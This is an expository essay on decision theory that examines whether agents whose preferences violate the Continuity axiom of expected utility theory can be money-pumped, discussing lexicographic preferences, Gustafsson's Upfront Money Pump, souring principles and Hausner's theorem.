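# Can an Agent with Discontinuous Preferences Be Money-Pumped?

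## Lotteries, the Continuity axiom and three kinds of discontinuity

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and philosophy, of rational choice under risk. The agent assigns each possible outcome a utility, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option and chooses the option with the highest total. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms will choose as if it did this calculation. Philosophers often defend such axioms by pointing to money pumps, which are sets of offers that lead an agent, acting on its own preferences, to pay for something it could have kept for free. This argument is familiar for three of the axioms, but it is much less clear that it works for the fourth, Continuity, and decision theorists disagree about whether it does.

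Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, takes an example from a 1953 article by the economist Armen Alchian. Someone prefers two candy bars to one, and prefers either to sudden death, but will not accept any risk of sudden death, however small, for a chance of getting the second bar. This refusal violates Continuity, even though many people would call it prudent.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

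In this theory, an outcome is a description of how things turn out that covers everything the agent cares about. A lottery (many philosophers say "prospect") is a probability distribution over outcomes. A sure thing is a lottery that gives a single outcome probability 1. XpZ is the mixture that gives X with probability p and Z with probability 1 − p. X and Z may themselves be lotteries, in which case the agent multiplies the probabilities, so a half chance of a half chance of $100 is a quarter chance of $100.

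The first axiom, Completeness, requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The second, Transitivity, requires that if the agent considers X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then the agent considers X at least as good as Z.

Independence requires that if an agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers the mixture XpZ to the mixture YpZ, for any third lottery Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water, since the coin and the water are the same in both. A weaker version only forbids the agent from reversing its preference after the mixing, so the agent may become indifferent. Gustafsson points out that this weaker version and the other three axioms are not enough to derive expected utility theory.

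The remaining axiom is Continuity, stated exactly below. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that the agent finds X at least as good as Y exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high for X as for Y. This is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which in its basic form covers lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes. The function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. For example, if an agent's utilities for three outcomes are 10, 20 and 30, multiplying by 10 and adding 15 gives 115, 215 and 315, which represent the same preferences. The numbers 100, 200 and 350 rank the three outcomes correctly but misrepresent the agent's preferences over lotteries, because they give a coin flip between the first and third outcomes an expected value of 225, more than the second outcome's 200, when the agent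 is indifferent between the two.

The proof uses Continuity to guarantee that every outcome has a utility. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. The utility of any outcome Y in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between Y for sure and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. In the candy bar example, no such p exists for one bar, so it has no utility on the scale from death to two bars. Two bars for certain are better than one, but two bars with any chance of death are worse than one.

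### What Continuity requires

As Gustafsson states it, the axiom requires that if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that the agent prefers XpZ to Y and prefers Y to XqZ. A gamble between the best and worst options can therefore rank above or below the middle one, depending on its probabilities.

Others state the axiom in terms of indifference. Stefánsson's version, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, requires that for any three outcomes ranked in this way there is some p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which the agent is indifferent between the middle outcome and the gamble. Given the other three axioms, the two formulations are equivalent.

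Neither formulation limits how close to 1 the probability may have to be. An agent that demands a 0.999999999 chance of survival before it gambles for a second candy bar satisfies Continuity. The axiom excludes an agent that refuses at every probability below 1. Stefánsson mentions that the standard reply to people who find such a refusal natural is that someone who has dropped a £5 bill will cross the street again to pick it up. That person accepts a tiny risk of being killed by a car for a tiny gain. He adds, correctly, that this shows only what people do, not that someone who refused to cross would be irrational.

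Economists also use a condition called Mixture Continuity, which I. N. Herstein and John Milnor introduced in 1953. It holds when, for all lotteries X, Y and Z, the probabilities p at which XpY is at least as good as Z form a closed set, and so do the probabilities at which Z is at least as good as XpY. A closed set contains its boundary points, so if the mixtures at 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on are all at least as good as Z, the mixture at 0.5 must be as well.

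Given Completeness and Transitivity, Mixture Continuity is stronger than Continuity. A gambler who cares only about whether the chance of winning is above 0.5 satisfies Continuity but violates Mixture Continuity. This gambler considers all lotteries above 0.5 equally good and all others equally bad, so there are no three lotteries X, Y and Z with X preferred to Y and Y preferred to Z, and Continuity holds trivially. Mixture Continuity fails because the chances of winning that are as good as a sure win are exactly those above 0.5, and that set does not include its boundary point, 0.5.

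With the stronger continuity condition, the theorem needs only a weak form of Independence. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare set out this version, due to Herstein and Milnor, in which an agent that is indifferent between two things stays indifferent after each is mixed half and half with the same third thing. But an agent that satisfies all four of the original axioms satisfies both continuity conditions, because its expected utility is a straight line in p.

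*Continuity* is an unfortunate name for the axiom because the word has several meanings. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), which presents computer-checked proofs of the theorem, explains the axiom intuitively as a transition that happens smoothly, "without sudden jumps", but that phrase doesn't specify what would jump. In *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory*, Uyanik and Khan (2022) observe that economists use "continuous" in many senses for both functions and preferences. Some of these senses rely on a notion of closeness between the things the agent chooses among, such as amounts of money or hours of leisure. Others, including Mixture Continuity and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom, rely only on closeness between probabilities. Much confusion about whether discontinuous agents are exploitable comes from failing to distinguish these senses.

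### A jump in the utility of money

Suppose an agent must pay a debt of $100 tonight. The utility of x dollars is x below $100 and x + 50 from $100 up. The cent that takes the agent from $99.99 to $100 adds 50.01 units of utility, while every other cent adds 0.01. As a function of money, utility is therefore discontinuous at $100.

Continuity still holds. Suppose $100, $99 and $0 have utilities 150, 99 and 0. A 0.7 chance of $100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 0.7 × 150 = 105, so the agent prefers it to a sure $99. A 0.6 chance has an expected utility of 90, so the agent prefers the sure $99. The tipping point is 0.66. Any three outcomes have such a tipping point, because the expected utility of XpZ is p × u(X) + (1 − p) × u(Z), which moves in a straight line from u(Z) to u(X) as p goes from 0 to 1. The jump in utility affects where the line starts and ends, but the line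 still passes through every value in between, including u(Y).

No sum of money has a utility of 120 for this agent, but a 0.8 chance of $100 does. *The Smooth Value of Lumpy Goods*, an essay on Lee Fennell's book *Slices and Lumps*, makes the general point that utility may jump as the quantity of a good increases, but the utility scale has no gaps because lotteries fill them. The essay's example is Teddy, who spends his leisure on half-hour television shows. He prefers two hours of leisure to an hour and a half, but he doesn't prefer an hour and 59 minutes to an hour and a half, because the extra 29 minutes are no use to him. His preferences violate Gérard Debreu's condition for preferences over bundles of goods, under which anyone who prefers one bundle to another must also prefer every bundle close enough to the first, but they don't violate any of the four axioms. Teddy will prefer a lottery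 between two hours and one hour to a certain hour and a half, as long as the chance of getting only one hour is small enough.

An agent with a jump like this can look reckless while maximising expected utility. With $80 in hand, the debtor would rather have a coin flip between $50 and $100 than keep the $80, even though the flip is worth only $75 on average. The debtor's preferences violate none of the axioms, so a money pump that relies on a violation would not work.

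Smooth preferences over sure outcomes also do not guarantee Continuity over lotteries. Stefánsson considers a person who, where there is no risk, simply wants as much lifetime income as possible, and income is a smooth quantity. The same person might still refuse to exchange a very high income for any gamble between that income plus a dollar a year and no income at all.

### A jump at one probability

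Now suppose the jump is in the probabilities. An agent values a chance p of winning $100 and otherwise nothing at 100 × p, except that it values a chance of exactly one half at 80, perhaps because it likes fair coins. As p increases, the value rises steadily to just below 50, jumps to 80 when p is one half, then drops back to just above 50 and keeps rising. We can call this a spike.

The agent ranks these lotteries by a number, so its ranking is complete and transitive, but it violates Continuity. Let X be the half chance, worth 80, let Y be a 0.7 chance, worth 70, and let Z be nothing. The agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, so Continuity requires that it prefer some mixture of X and Z to Y. But a mixture that gives X with probability p < 1 and Z otherwise is a p/2 chance, which is below one half and so worth less than 50. The agent therefore prefers Y to every such mixture. Even at p = 0.999,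 the mixture is a 0.4995 chance, worth 49.95.

A downward spike violates the other half of the axiom. Suppose the half chance is worth only 20, and compare it with a sure $100 and a 0.3 chance, which is worth 30. Every mixture of the sure $100 and the half chance gives more than a half chance of the money, so every mixture is worth more than 50 and none is worse than the 0.3 chance. In both cases, the violation requires a lottery whose value lies in the gap. The gambler who divides all lotteries into just two classes also has a jump at one half, but satisfies Continuity because no lottery ranks between the two classes.

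A spike also violates Independence, and that will matter a good deal for whether anyone can exploit it.

### Lexicographic priority

In the candy-bar case, by contrast, the agent ranks options by survival first and considers candy only to break ties. Such preferences are called lexicographic, after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter counts only if the first letters are the same.

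We can represent such preferences with lists of numbers instead of single numbers. The first entry is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and the second is the number of bars. Two bars are then (1, 2), one bar is (1, 1), and death is (0, 0). A lottery that gives two bars with probability p and death otherwise has the expected values (p, 2p). The agent compares first entries and uses second entries only to break ties. If p is below 1, the lottery's first entry is smaller than that of (1, 1), so the agent prefers one bar for certain, however close p is to 1.

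The agent violates Continuity but still satisfies Independence, because mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, shrinks the difference between their lists without changing which entry differs first or in which direction. According to *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent that gives up Continuity but keeps the other axioms still compares lotteries by expected utility, except that the utilities are vectors, which it compares lexicographically. If Continuity holds too, each vector has only one entry. Some philosophers defend lexicographic preferences as a theory of choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that Bartha and DesRoches have proposed a lexicographic utility theory to make the precautionary principle exact.

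Whether the priority extends to chances matters. *The Smooth Value of Lumpy Goods* describes Henry, who always prefers more children to fewer, and more money to less when the number of children is the same. This is a lexicographic ranking of sure outcomes, but a single number can represent it: the number of children plus an increasing function of money that always stays below 1. Suppose the function assigns 0 to $0 and 0.5 to $100,000. If Henry maximises the expectation of this number, he prefers a 60 per cent chance of one child, without money, to $100,000 and no child, but prefers the $100,000 to a 40 per cent chance of the child. He therefore trades chances of children for money, and Continuity holds.

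The essay contrasts Henry with Monica, who puts money first and leisure second. Because money is infinitely divisible, no real-valued utility function can represent even her ranking of sure bundles. For each amount of money, such a function would need an interval between the utility of that amount with less leisure and its utility with more. These intervals could not overlap, so each would contain a different rational number. This is impossible because there are more real amounts of money than rational numbers. Any ranking of lotteries that includes Monica's preferences must therefore break at least one of the four axioms, since together they would guarantee her a utility function.

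Lexicographic priority can violate Continuity in two ways. In both, the agent prefers A to B and B to C.

In the optimist form, the agent prefers ApC to B for every p strictly between 0 and 1. A is so good that any chance of it beats the middle option, B. For example, suppose a patient values a cure above any amount of money. If A is the cure, B is $1,000 without the cure, and C is neither, the patient prefers a one-in-a-billion chance of the cure to $1,000 for certain.

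In the pessimist form, the agent prefers B to ApC for every such p. C is so bad that even the slightest chance of it makes the gamble worse than B. The person with the candy bars is a pessimist in this sense, and so is the person who will not risk a high income for one more dollar a year.

Gustafsson shows that these are the only two forms that need separate treatment. In principle, there are two more. The agent might be unable to compare B with some mixture of A and C, but Completeness rules that out. Or the agent might be indifferent between B and the mixture at some probability p, yet find no mixture better than B, or none worse. Transitivity and Independence together rule this out. If q is a probability above p and r is one below it, then Independence implies that the agent, who prefers A to C, also prefers AqC to ApC and ApC to ArC. Since the agent is indifferent between ApC and B, it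 follows by Transitivity that it prefers AqC to B and B to ArC, which satisfies Continuity.

The spikes also fit these two forms. With the upward spike, the agent prefers the 0.7 chance to every mixture of the half chance with nothing, which is the pessimist form. The downward spike gives the optimist form. So we cannot tell which kind of discontinuity an agent has from its preferences over a single triple. We have to check whether Independence holds across the rest of its preferences.

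In *Money pumping*, a 2009 post on the rationality forum LessWrong, the researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that an agent is vulnerable to money pumps only to the extent that it departs from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and treated Continuity as a technical assumption. A commenter objected that the post did not explain why discontinuous preferences must lead to money pumping. The discussion led to the example of a spike, a utility function on which mixing two outcomes at certain isolated probabilities is better than either outcome alone. Another commenter dismissed the axiom as unimportant because it only rules out lexicographic preferences. That is true for agents that satisfy Independence, but the agent with the spike violates Independence.

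## What counts as being money-pumped, and why a pump needs a price

The first money pump in print appeared in 1955, in a paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes, who credited it to Norman Dalkey. In Gustafsson's retelling, a university offers someone a full professorship at $5,000 a year. The candidate prefers this post to an associate professorship at $5,500, because it brings more prestige and pays only $500 less, and prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000 for the same reason. But the candidate prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the prestige.

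The dean, who knows all this, offers to replace the full professorship with the assistant post for $20, and the candidate pays. The candidate then pays another $20 to exchange the assistant post for the associate post, and another $20 to exchange that for the full professorship. The candidate now has the original offer and $60 less, and the dean can start again.

Let A be the full professorship, B the associate post and C the assistant post. The candidate prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which violates Transitivity. The pump works if the dean charges just one fee, so let the first two swaps be free and let A− be the full professorship less $20.

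### Strong, weak and strict pumps

In *Money pumping*, Armstrong defines a money pump as a series of trades that brings the agent back to where it started. The agent must prefer at least one of the trades and be at least indifferent to the others. The exploiter profits by charging a tiny amount for a trade the agent prefers.

In a strong money pump, the agent returns to the same position, with the same assets and lotteries, before any lottery is drawn. The dean's pump is strong, so the dean can repeat it until the candidate runs out of money or changes preferences.

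In a weak money pump, the agent ends up with what it would have had without trading, but some lotteries have been drawn in the meantime. Suppose someone has a ticket that gives tea if a coin lands heads and water if it lands tails. They prefer tea to coffee, but would rather have the same ticket with coffee in place of tea, which violates Independence. Before the flip, the exploiter charges them a penny to swap the tea ticket for the coffee ticket. If the coin lands heads, the exploiter offers tea in exchange for the coffee, and they accept. If it lands tails, they get water, as they would have anyway. Either way they have lost a penny and gained nothing, but the exploiter needs a new ticket and a new flip to do it again.

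A pump of either kind is strict if the agent prefers every trade in it, rather than being indifferent to some.

"Weak" means something different in the literature on betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a net loss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains. In a weak Dutch book, the bettor may lose or break even but cannot gain. *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968) quotes Abner Shimony's definition of betting rates that expose someone to a weak Dutch book, and describes such rates as strictly incoherent. Someone who bets a dollar, with no chance of profit, that a dart will miss one exact point on the board has accepted such a bet, even though the probability of hitting that point is zero. Armstrong's weak pump is worse for the agent, because the tea drinker loses the penny however the coin lands.

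### Paying for what you could have kept

Gustafsson's Principle of Unexploitability gives an exact standard of exploitation. Suppose an agent knows the whole decision problem it faces, and exactly one of its available plans is to walk away from every offer, which would leave it with X. Suppose also that a second plan would leave it with a souring of X, the same prospect made certainly worse in one respect the agent cares about. If the agent prefers X to the souring, it is irrational for it to follow the second plan.

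The agent has to know what is coming, because losing to someone with better information is no sign of irrationality. The agent's final outcome has to be compared with what they would have had by walking away, because an exploiter has to gain something without giving anything up. Someone who starts with A and ends up with a soured B has paid a fee, but has also received B, which they may have wanted.

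Missing out on a gain does not count as exploitation. Gustafsson imagines an infinite series of offers that each add to the agent's money, but anyone who accepts all of them must return everything and pay a fee. Anyone who prefers more money to less has to stop somewhere, and so misses out on a sure gain. If that were a sign of irrationality, preferring more money to less would be irrational.

The loss in a money pump can be tiny, and the situation very unlikely to arise. Gustafsson argues that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on which offers they happen to get, so preferences are irrational if they lead to exploitation in even one possible situation. But the loss must be certain, so he needs a separate notion, limit exploitation, for agents who pay a fixed amount for a change that will almost certainly make no difference.

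### Foresight and the Upfront Money Pump

A candidate who knows the dean's offers in advance can escape the standard pump by reasoning backwards from the last one. At that point the candidate would have B and would pay to get A−. So accepting the second offer, B in exchange for C, leads to A−, while refusing it means keeping C. The candidate prefers C to A−, so would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to C, which the candidate prefers to A. The candidate swaps once, keeps the assistant post and pays nothing.

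This method is called backward induction. In 2000 Wlodek Rabinowicz found a pump that works against agents who use it. The exploiter repeats any offer the agent refuses. But this pump relies on the questionable assumption that the agent trusts itself to choose rationally even at points it could reach only by choosing irrationally.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, removed this assumption by putting the fee first. In their Upfront Money Pump, the candidate starts with A, and the dean announces three offers. The candidate can pay $20 now to keep A and end the trading. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer B for A, and if they refuse that too, C for A.

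At the last offer, the candidate would take C, which it prefers to A. When the dean offers B, the real choice is therefore between B and C, and the candidate would take B. So at the start the real choice is between A− and B. The candidate prefers A−, so it pays $20 to keep a post it could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

Each choice that backward induction recommends here ends the trading, so the candidate only has to trust its rationality at points that it can reach by choosing rationally. Suppose it were rational to refuse to pay the $20. The candidate would then face the offer of B still rational and still trusting its own rationality. It would foresee that if it refused B it would take C, and it prefers B to C, so the only rational choice would be to take B. Refusing to pay would therefore lead to B, which the candidate likes less than A−, so refusing could not have been rational.

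Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also describe a ruinous version with a long series of offers, in which each earlier offer costs a cent more than the one after it. The candidate pays $1,000,000.02 at the start to keep A. This works only if the candidate would pay one more cent for the better post at every level of wealth along the way.

Another defence is resolute choice, in which the candidate decides at the start to refuse every offer and sticks to the plan. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of this and rejects them all. If the candidate still prefers C to A when the last offer comes, refusing it means acting against its current preference. If making the plan changes the candidate's preferences, the candidate has given up the cycle, which is what the argument was meant to show it should do. And if the candidate wants to stick to the plan for its own sake, it is like someone who sits through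 a bad film because the ticket was expensive. These replies rely on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. The post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies this principle as the critical assumption, and someone who thinks that past plans can bind an agent will reject it. But resolute choice is equally available to agents who violate Transitivity, Independence or Continuity, so it doesn't show whether discontinuous preferences are any safer than the others.

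### The assumption that every preference has a price

In all of these pumps, the candidate at some point pays for a post it prefers. This step relies on a principle that Gustafsson calls Unidimensional Continuity of Preference: if an agent prefers X to Y, then there is some souring of X that the agent likes less than X but still prefers to Y. The idea is that anyone who prefers X to Y must prefer it by some margin, and so would give up at least a little to have it. Without this principle, an agent with cyclic preferences could escape every pump by never paying for anything.

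This is usually a safe assumption. In *A Deluxe Money Pump* (Dougherty 2014), the ice cream seller Mr Whippee lets his customers decide how small a fee to pay, as long as they pay something. Someone who refuses to pay even the smallest fee they can think of for a different flavour hardly seems to prefer it. But the discussion in *a confusion about preference orderings* lists the assumption among the substantive ones that a pump needs. *On Money-Pump Arguments* objects that pumps depend on some resource that the agent always values, and that Gustafsson can mostly do without money only because this principle takes its place.

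Despite its name, the principle differs from the Continuity axiom, which is about the probabilities in a mixture. The principle is about whether some losses are small enough not to reverse a preference. The person who won't risk death for a second candy bar violates Continuity, but still prefers two bars less a crumb to one bar, and one bar less a crumb to any gamble that might end in death. A crumb is therefore a small enough loss to serve as the price of either trade.

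Armstrong makes a similar assumption when he deals with indifference. If the agent is indifferent to a trade, Armstrong adds a tiny trinket to make the agent prefer it, and recovers the trinkets later. So he thinks there is usually no difference between a pump and a strict pump, though he allows exceptions for some odd preferences. The method works only if a trinket is enough to break the indifference and the agent later prefers some trade strongly enough to accept it while also giving back the trinkets.

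Either condition can fail. Gustafsson discusses someone who is indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and also between the free trip to Austin and a $1 trip to Boston. A dollar does not break this person's indifference, so a trinket might not either. Gustafsson replies that a different pump he designed for agents who cannot compare their options would work against this person. The other condition, that the agent would accept a trade while giving back the trinkets, is again the assumption that preferences have a margin.

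Gustafsson uses the two conditions together to handle a cycle that includes an indifference. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C, but be indifferent between C and A. If A is soured, meaning made slightly worse, but the agent still prefers it to B, then the agent should now prefer C to the soured A, because it was indifferent between C and the original. It therefore prefers the soured A to B, B to C, and C to the soured A. This cycle has no indifference in it, and the Upfront Money Pump works on it.

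### Two agents who won't pay a cent

Suppose an agent always prefers more money to less, whatever the colour of its scarf. When the sums are equal, it prefers red to green, green to blue, and blue to red.

The agent has $10 and a red scarf. An exploiter offers a blue scarf for the red one, then a green one for the blue, then a red one for the green. The agent prefers each scarf it is offered to the one it has, so it accepts every trade and ends up where it began. By Armstrong's definition, this is both a strong and a strict money pump. But the exploiter can't make any money from it. If the last trade costs a cent, the agent must choose between a red scarf with $9.99 and a green scarf with $10, and it keeps the green scarf. In the Upfront Money Pump, it refuses to pay the fee, swaps its red scarf for the green one and keeps its $10.

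Armstrong's proof that intransitive preferences allow a strong pump shows that the agent would accept some circle of trades. The claim that the exploiter can charge a penny each time round also depends on preferences having a margin, and this agent's preferences between colours have none.

The agent also violates Continuity, provided that it compares lotteries by their expected money first. It prefers $10 and a red scarf to $10 and a green scarf, which it prefers to $9.99 and a red scarf. But any mixture of the two red-scarf options has an expected value below $10, so the agent prefers $10 and a green scarf to every such mixture. Its violation of Continuity protects it from losing money through its violation of Transitivity.

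The other agent is the debtor described earlier, for whom reaching $100 adds an extra 50 units of utility. The debtor prefers a sure $100, worth 150 units, to a 0.8 chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, worth 120. Despite this 30-unit margin, the debtor would not pay even one cent of the $100 to get it instead of the gamble, because the remaining $99.99 is worth only 99.99 units.

The debtor would, however, forgo money to get the sure $100. Adding a guaranteed $29 to the gamble would raise its expected utility to 149, and the debtor would still choose the sure $100. So this preference has a price if we measure it by the money the debtor would turn down, but not if the debtor has to pay out of the $100.

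The debtor satisfies all four axioms, so an expected-utility maximiser can prefer one option to another without being willing to pay any amount of money for it. We therefore cannot require every rational agent to have a price in money for whatever it prefers.

The debtor's jump gives much less protection than the scarf owner's ranking, which puts money first and so rules out paying at any level of wealth. Suppose another person with the same debt also had the cyclic preferences about scarves, and would normally pay up to $5 for a preferred colour. With exactly $100, this person would refuse to pay a cent, because doing so would lower their utility by 50.01 units. With $150, paying a cent would lower it by only 0.01 units, so the exploiter can collect, and one such situation is enough by Gustafsson's standard.

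### Charging in something other than money

Gustafsson replies to both cases that the souring doesn't have to be a loss of money, because rationality has no special connection with money. The exploiter can make the agent worse off in any respect the agent cares about.

This works for the debtor, as long as they care about something besides money. Suppose ten minutes in the rain lowers the debtor's utility by one unit. A sure $100 after ten minutes in the rain then has a utility of 149, still well above 120.

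If the debtor cares only about money, the exploiter can charge a chance of a loss. Gustafsson suggests a probabilistic version of his principle for agents who care only about things that come in indivisible units, such as the smallest coin. It requires that if an agent prefers X to Y, the agent also prefers some lottery between X and a soured X to Y. The debtor meets this condition. A coin flip between $100 and $99.99 has an expected utility of 124.995, so the debtor would accept an even chance of losing a cent to have $100 rather than the gamble.

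This works because of the Continuity axiom, which implies that if an agent prefers X to Y, and Y to the soured X, it also prefers some mixture of X and the soured X to Y. An agent that satisfies Continuity can therefore refuse every sure loss as the price of trading Y for X, yet accept some chance of loss.

The scarf owner is harder to exploit because it won't risk any money for colour. Even a one-in-a-million chance of losing a cent lowers its expected money, so it would rather have a scarf of the wrong colour than take that chance. The exploiter has to make it give up something it ranks below colour. Suppose the agent also dislikes loose threads, but only when the money and the colour are the same. It then prefers a red scarf with a loose thread to a perfect green one, and in the Upfront Money Pump it will accept a loose thread to keep its red scarf. The exploiter gains nothing from the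 loose thread, but by the Principle of Unexploitability the agent has still accepted a loss to keep something it could have kept without one.

An agent that ranks one good strictly above another may refuse to give up any of the more important good but agree to give up some of the less important one. If the scarf owner cares about nothing below colour, though, there is no lesser good for it to give up. Gustafsson counts Unidimensional Continuity of Preference as a requirement of rationality, so he could still call this agent irrational for violating it. But he could not say that the agent had been exploited, since it never loses anything.

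There may be other reasons to criticise the scarf owner's cycle. Gustafsson also gives a version of the argument without a series of trades, in which someone with cyclic preferences cannot make a stable choice when all three options are available at once. Levy points out in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that this follows only if the agent's preferences between pairs carry over to a choice among all three.

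### Do arbitrarily small payments exist?

The post *Intransitive Preferences You Can't Pump* argues that an agent with cyclic preferences can be safe even if it doesn't rank money above everything else. It may prefer A to B less strongly than it prefers to keep even the smallest sum of money. The exploiter could ask for a small chance of a dollar instead, but needs a physical way to produce that chance. A one-in-a-billion chance takes about 30 coin flips. If the agent would risk losing a dollar only at odds of one in Graham's number, a number far too large to write out in digits, nobody could flip enough coins. The agent would still trade around the cycle any number of times if the trades were free.

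A commenter replied that a cheap lottery ticket gives a small enough chance for practical purposes. The answer was that only the agent's own preferences determine what is small enough.

This is not a very strong objection to the theory. Expected utility theory is about preferences over all lotteries, including those that nobody could run, and Gustafsson's argument needs only a possible situation. Excluding tiny probabilities would also change what the Continuity axiom requires, because it may need exactly those probabilities. But the argument is right about actual losses. An agent that won't accept a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a dollar is refusing an expected loss of a ten-millionth of a cent, so nobody will make much money from its preferences. The post concludes that this agent is almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent between A, B and C.

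### Souring as an explicit premise

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, state the assumption openly. They consider people who dislike betting when they don't know the odds. Suppose one urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls, and another contains red and black balls in an unknown mix. Someone draws a ball from each. Whether the bet is on red or on black, an ambiguity-averse person would rather bet on the ball from the known urn.

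Now suppose this person will learn whether the two balls match. If they match, a bet on red pays the same with either urn. If they don't, a bet on red from the unknown urn pays exactly when a bet on black from the known urn does. So whatever they learn, the person will consider the unknown urn at least as good for a bet on red, unless they would favour red over black in the known urn after learning that the balls don't match. In that case, by the same reasoning, they will consider the unknown urn at least as good for a bet on black, whatever they learn. Either way, the person now prefers some bet on the known urn, X, to the bet on the same colour from the unknown urn, Y, but will consider Y at least as good as X whatever they learn.

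At the start of the pump, the person holds a slightly soured X. The exploiter offers to replace it immediately with a slightly worse X. If the person refuses, they will learn whether the balls match and then choose between the soured X and Y. They foresee that they would choose Y, but at the moment they prefer even the worse X to Y. So they accept the worse X, although they could have kept the soured X by refusing both offers.

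The argument uses two premises about souring. Under the Souring Principle, an agent always prefers a bet to a soured version of it. So if Y is at least as good as X, the agent strictly prefers Y to the soured X, much as Armstrong's trinket turns indifference into preference. Under Souring Continuity, if an agent prefers X to Y, some soured X ranks strictly between them, so the agent can be charged a fee for swapping Y for X and still prefer to swap.

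Elga and Gustafsson call these premises highly plausible, but they acknowledge that Souring Continuity excludes some people who care about ambiguity only to break ties. They don't count these people as ambiguity-sensitive, because their rational behaviour matches that of some people who don't care about ambiguity. Excluding them is reasonable in a paper about ambiguity, since economists and philosophers generally suppose that ambiguity-averse people would pay something to avoid it. But agents who use a good only to break ties are among the main cases in the dispute over Continuity. The person with the candy bars is one of them, and someone who cares only about survival could make the same choices if they happened to take the extra bar when it was safe.

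## The view that discontinuity alone does not make an agent exploitable

The person who won't risk death for a second candy bar satisfies every axiom except Continuity. On this view, such a person is safe from money pumps because the other three axioms are enough to prevent them. To lose something for certain, an agent has to accept a trade it prefers and then accept other trades that cancel the benefit, however the lotteries turn out. An agent that satisfies the other three axioms never does this, whether or not it satisfies Continuity.

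### Hausner's theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern briefly considered lexicographic utility in 1947, according to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025). Hausner and Wendel worked out the algebra in 1952, and Hausner and Robert Thrall applied it to lotteries in 1954.

By Hausner's theorem, as *Beyond Scalar Rewards* states it, preferences satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and Independence if and only if, for some whole number d, we can give every outcome a list of d numbers such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first lottery's expected list is higher. We take the expected value of each entry separately and compare two lists by the first entry in which they differ, as in the candy-bar case. If the agent violates Continuity, the lists need at least two entries.

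Ordinary utilities represent the same preferences if we change their zero point and unit. With these lists, we can change the zero point and unit of each entry, and we can also add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one. For instance, if the first entry measures survival and the second measures money, we can add 1,000 times the first entry to the second. This doesn't change the preferences, because the second entry matters only when two lotteries have the same first entry, and then we have added the same amount to both.

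Peter Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) gives a simpler derivation, which obtains the levels of the list by classifying the gaps between outcomes. Roughly, two gaps belong to the same level if a small enough chance of closing either one matters less than closing the other for certain. For the person with the candy bars, even a tiny chance of avoiding death matters more than the second bar, so the gap between death and one bar belongs to a higher level than the gap between one bar and two.

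A finite list is enough when there are finitely many possible outcomes, but there may be infinitely many levels when there are infinitely many outcomes. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) describes the more general lists that Hausner and Wendel used. These can be infinite, as long as any two different lists have a first entry where they differ.

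An agent that violates only Continuity still ranks every lottery on a single scale, although each point on the scale is a list of numbers rather than a single number. Trading for a lottery it prefers moves the agent up the scale, and trading for one it ranks equally leaves it at the same point.

### Survival first, then money

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* analyzes the case with one terrible outcome, which we can call death. Its Safety First axiom requires the agent to prefer any lottery with no chance of death to any lottery with some chance of it, however small that chance and however good the other outcomes. The agent still satisfies Continuity among lotteries with no chance of death.

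The agent then compares any two lotteries by their chance of survival, and considers anything else only if those chances are equal. For example, it prefers a 99 per cent chance of surviving with $1,000 to a 98.9 per cent chance of surviving with $1,000,000. We can treat each lottery as a 1 per cent chance of death and a 99 per cent chance of something else. In the first lottery, the something else is $1,000 and certain survival. In the second, it is a gamble with about a one-in-a-thousand chance of death and $1,000,000 otherwise. By Safety First, the agent prefers the $1,000 and certain survival. By Independence, it keeps this preference when we mix each option with the same 1 per cent chance of death, which gives the two original lotteries.

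If the agent values each dollar equally, we can represent these preferences by assigning the pair (−1, 0) to death and the pair (0, x) to surviving with x dollars.

| Lottery | Expected list |
|---|---|
| 99% chance of surviving with $1,000 | (−0.01, 990) |
| 99% chance of surviving, then a coin flip between $3,000 and nothing | (−0.01, 1,485) |
| 98.9% chance of surviving with $1,000,000 | (−0.011, 989,000) |

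The agent ranks the second lottery highest, because it has the same first entry as the first lottery and a higher second entry. The third lottery ranks lowest, and no amount of money would change that.

This agent's willingness to pay a great deal for a little safety does not by itself make it exploitable, because anyone who sells it safety has to supply some.

### Strong pumps

A strong money pump returns the agent to its original lottery through a series of trades. The agent must consider each new lottery at least as good as the one it replaces, and at least one of them better. By Transitivity, the agent would then have to prefer the original lottery to itself, which no agent does.

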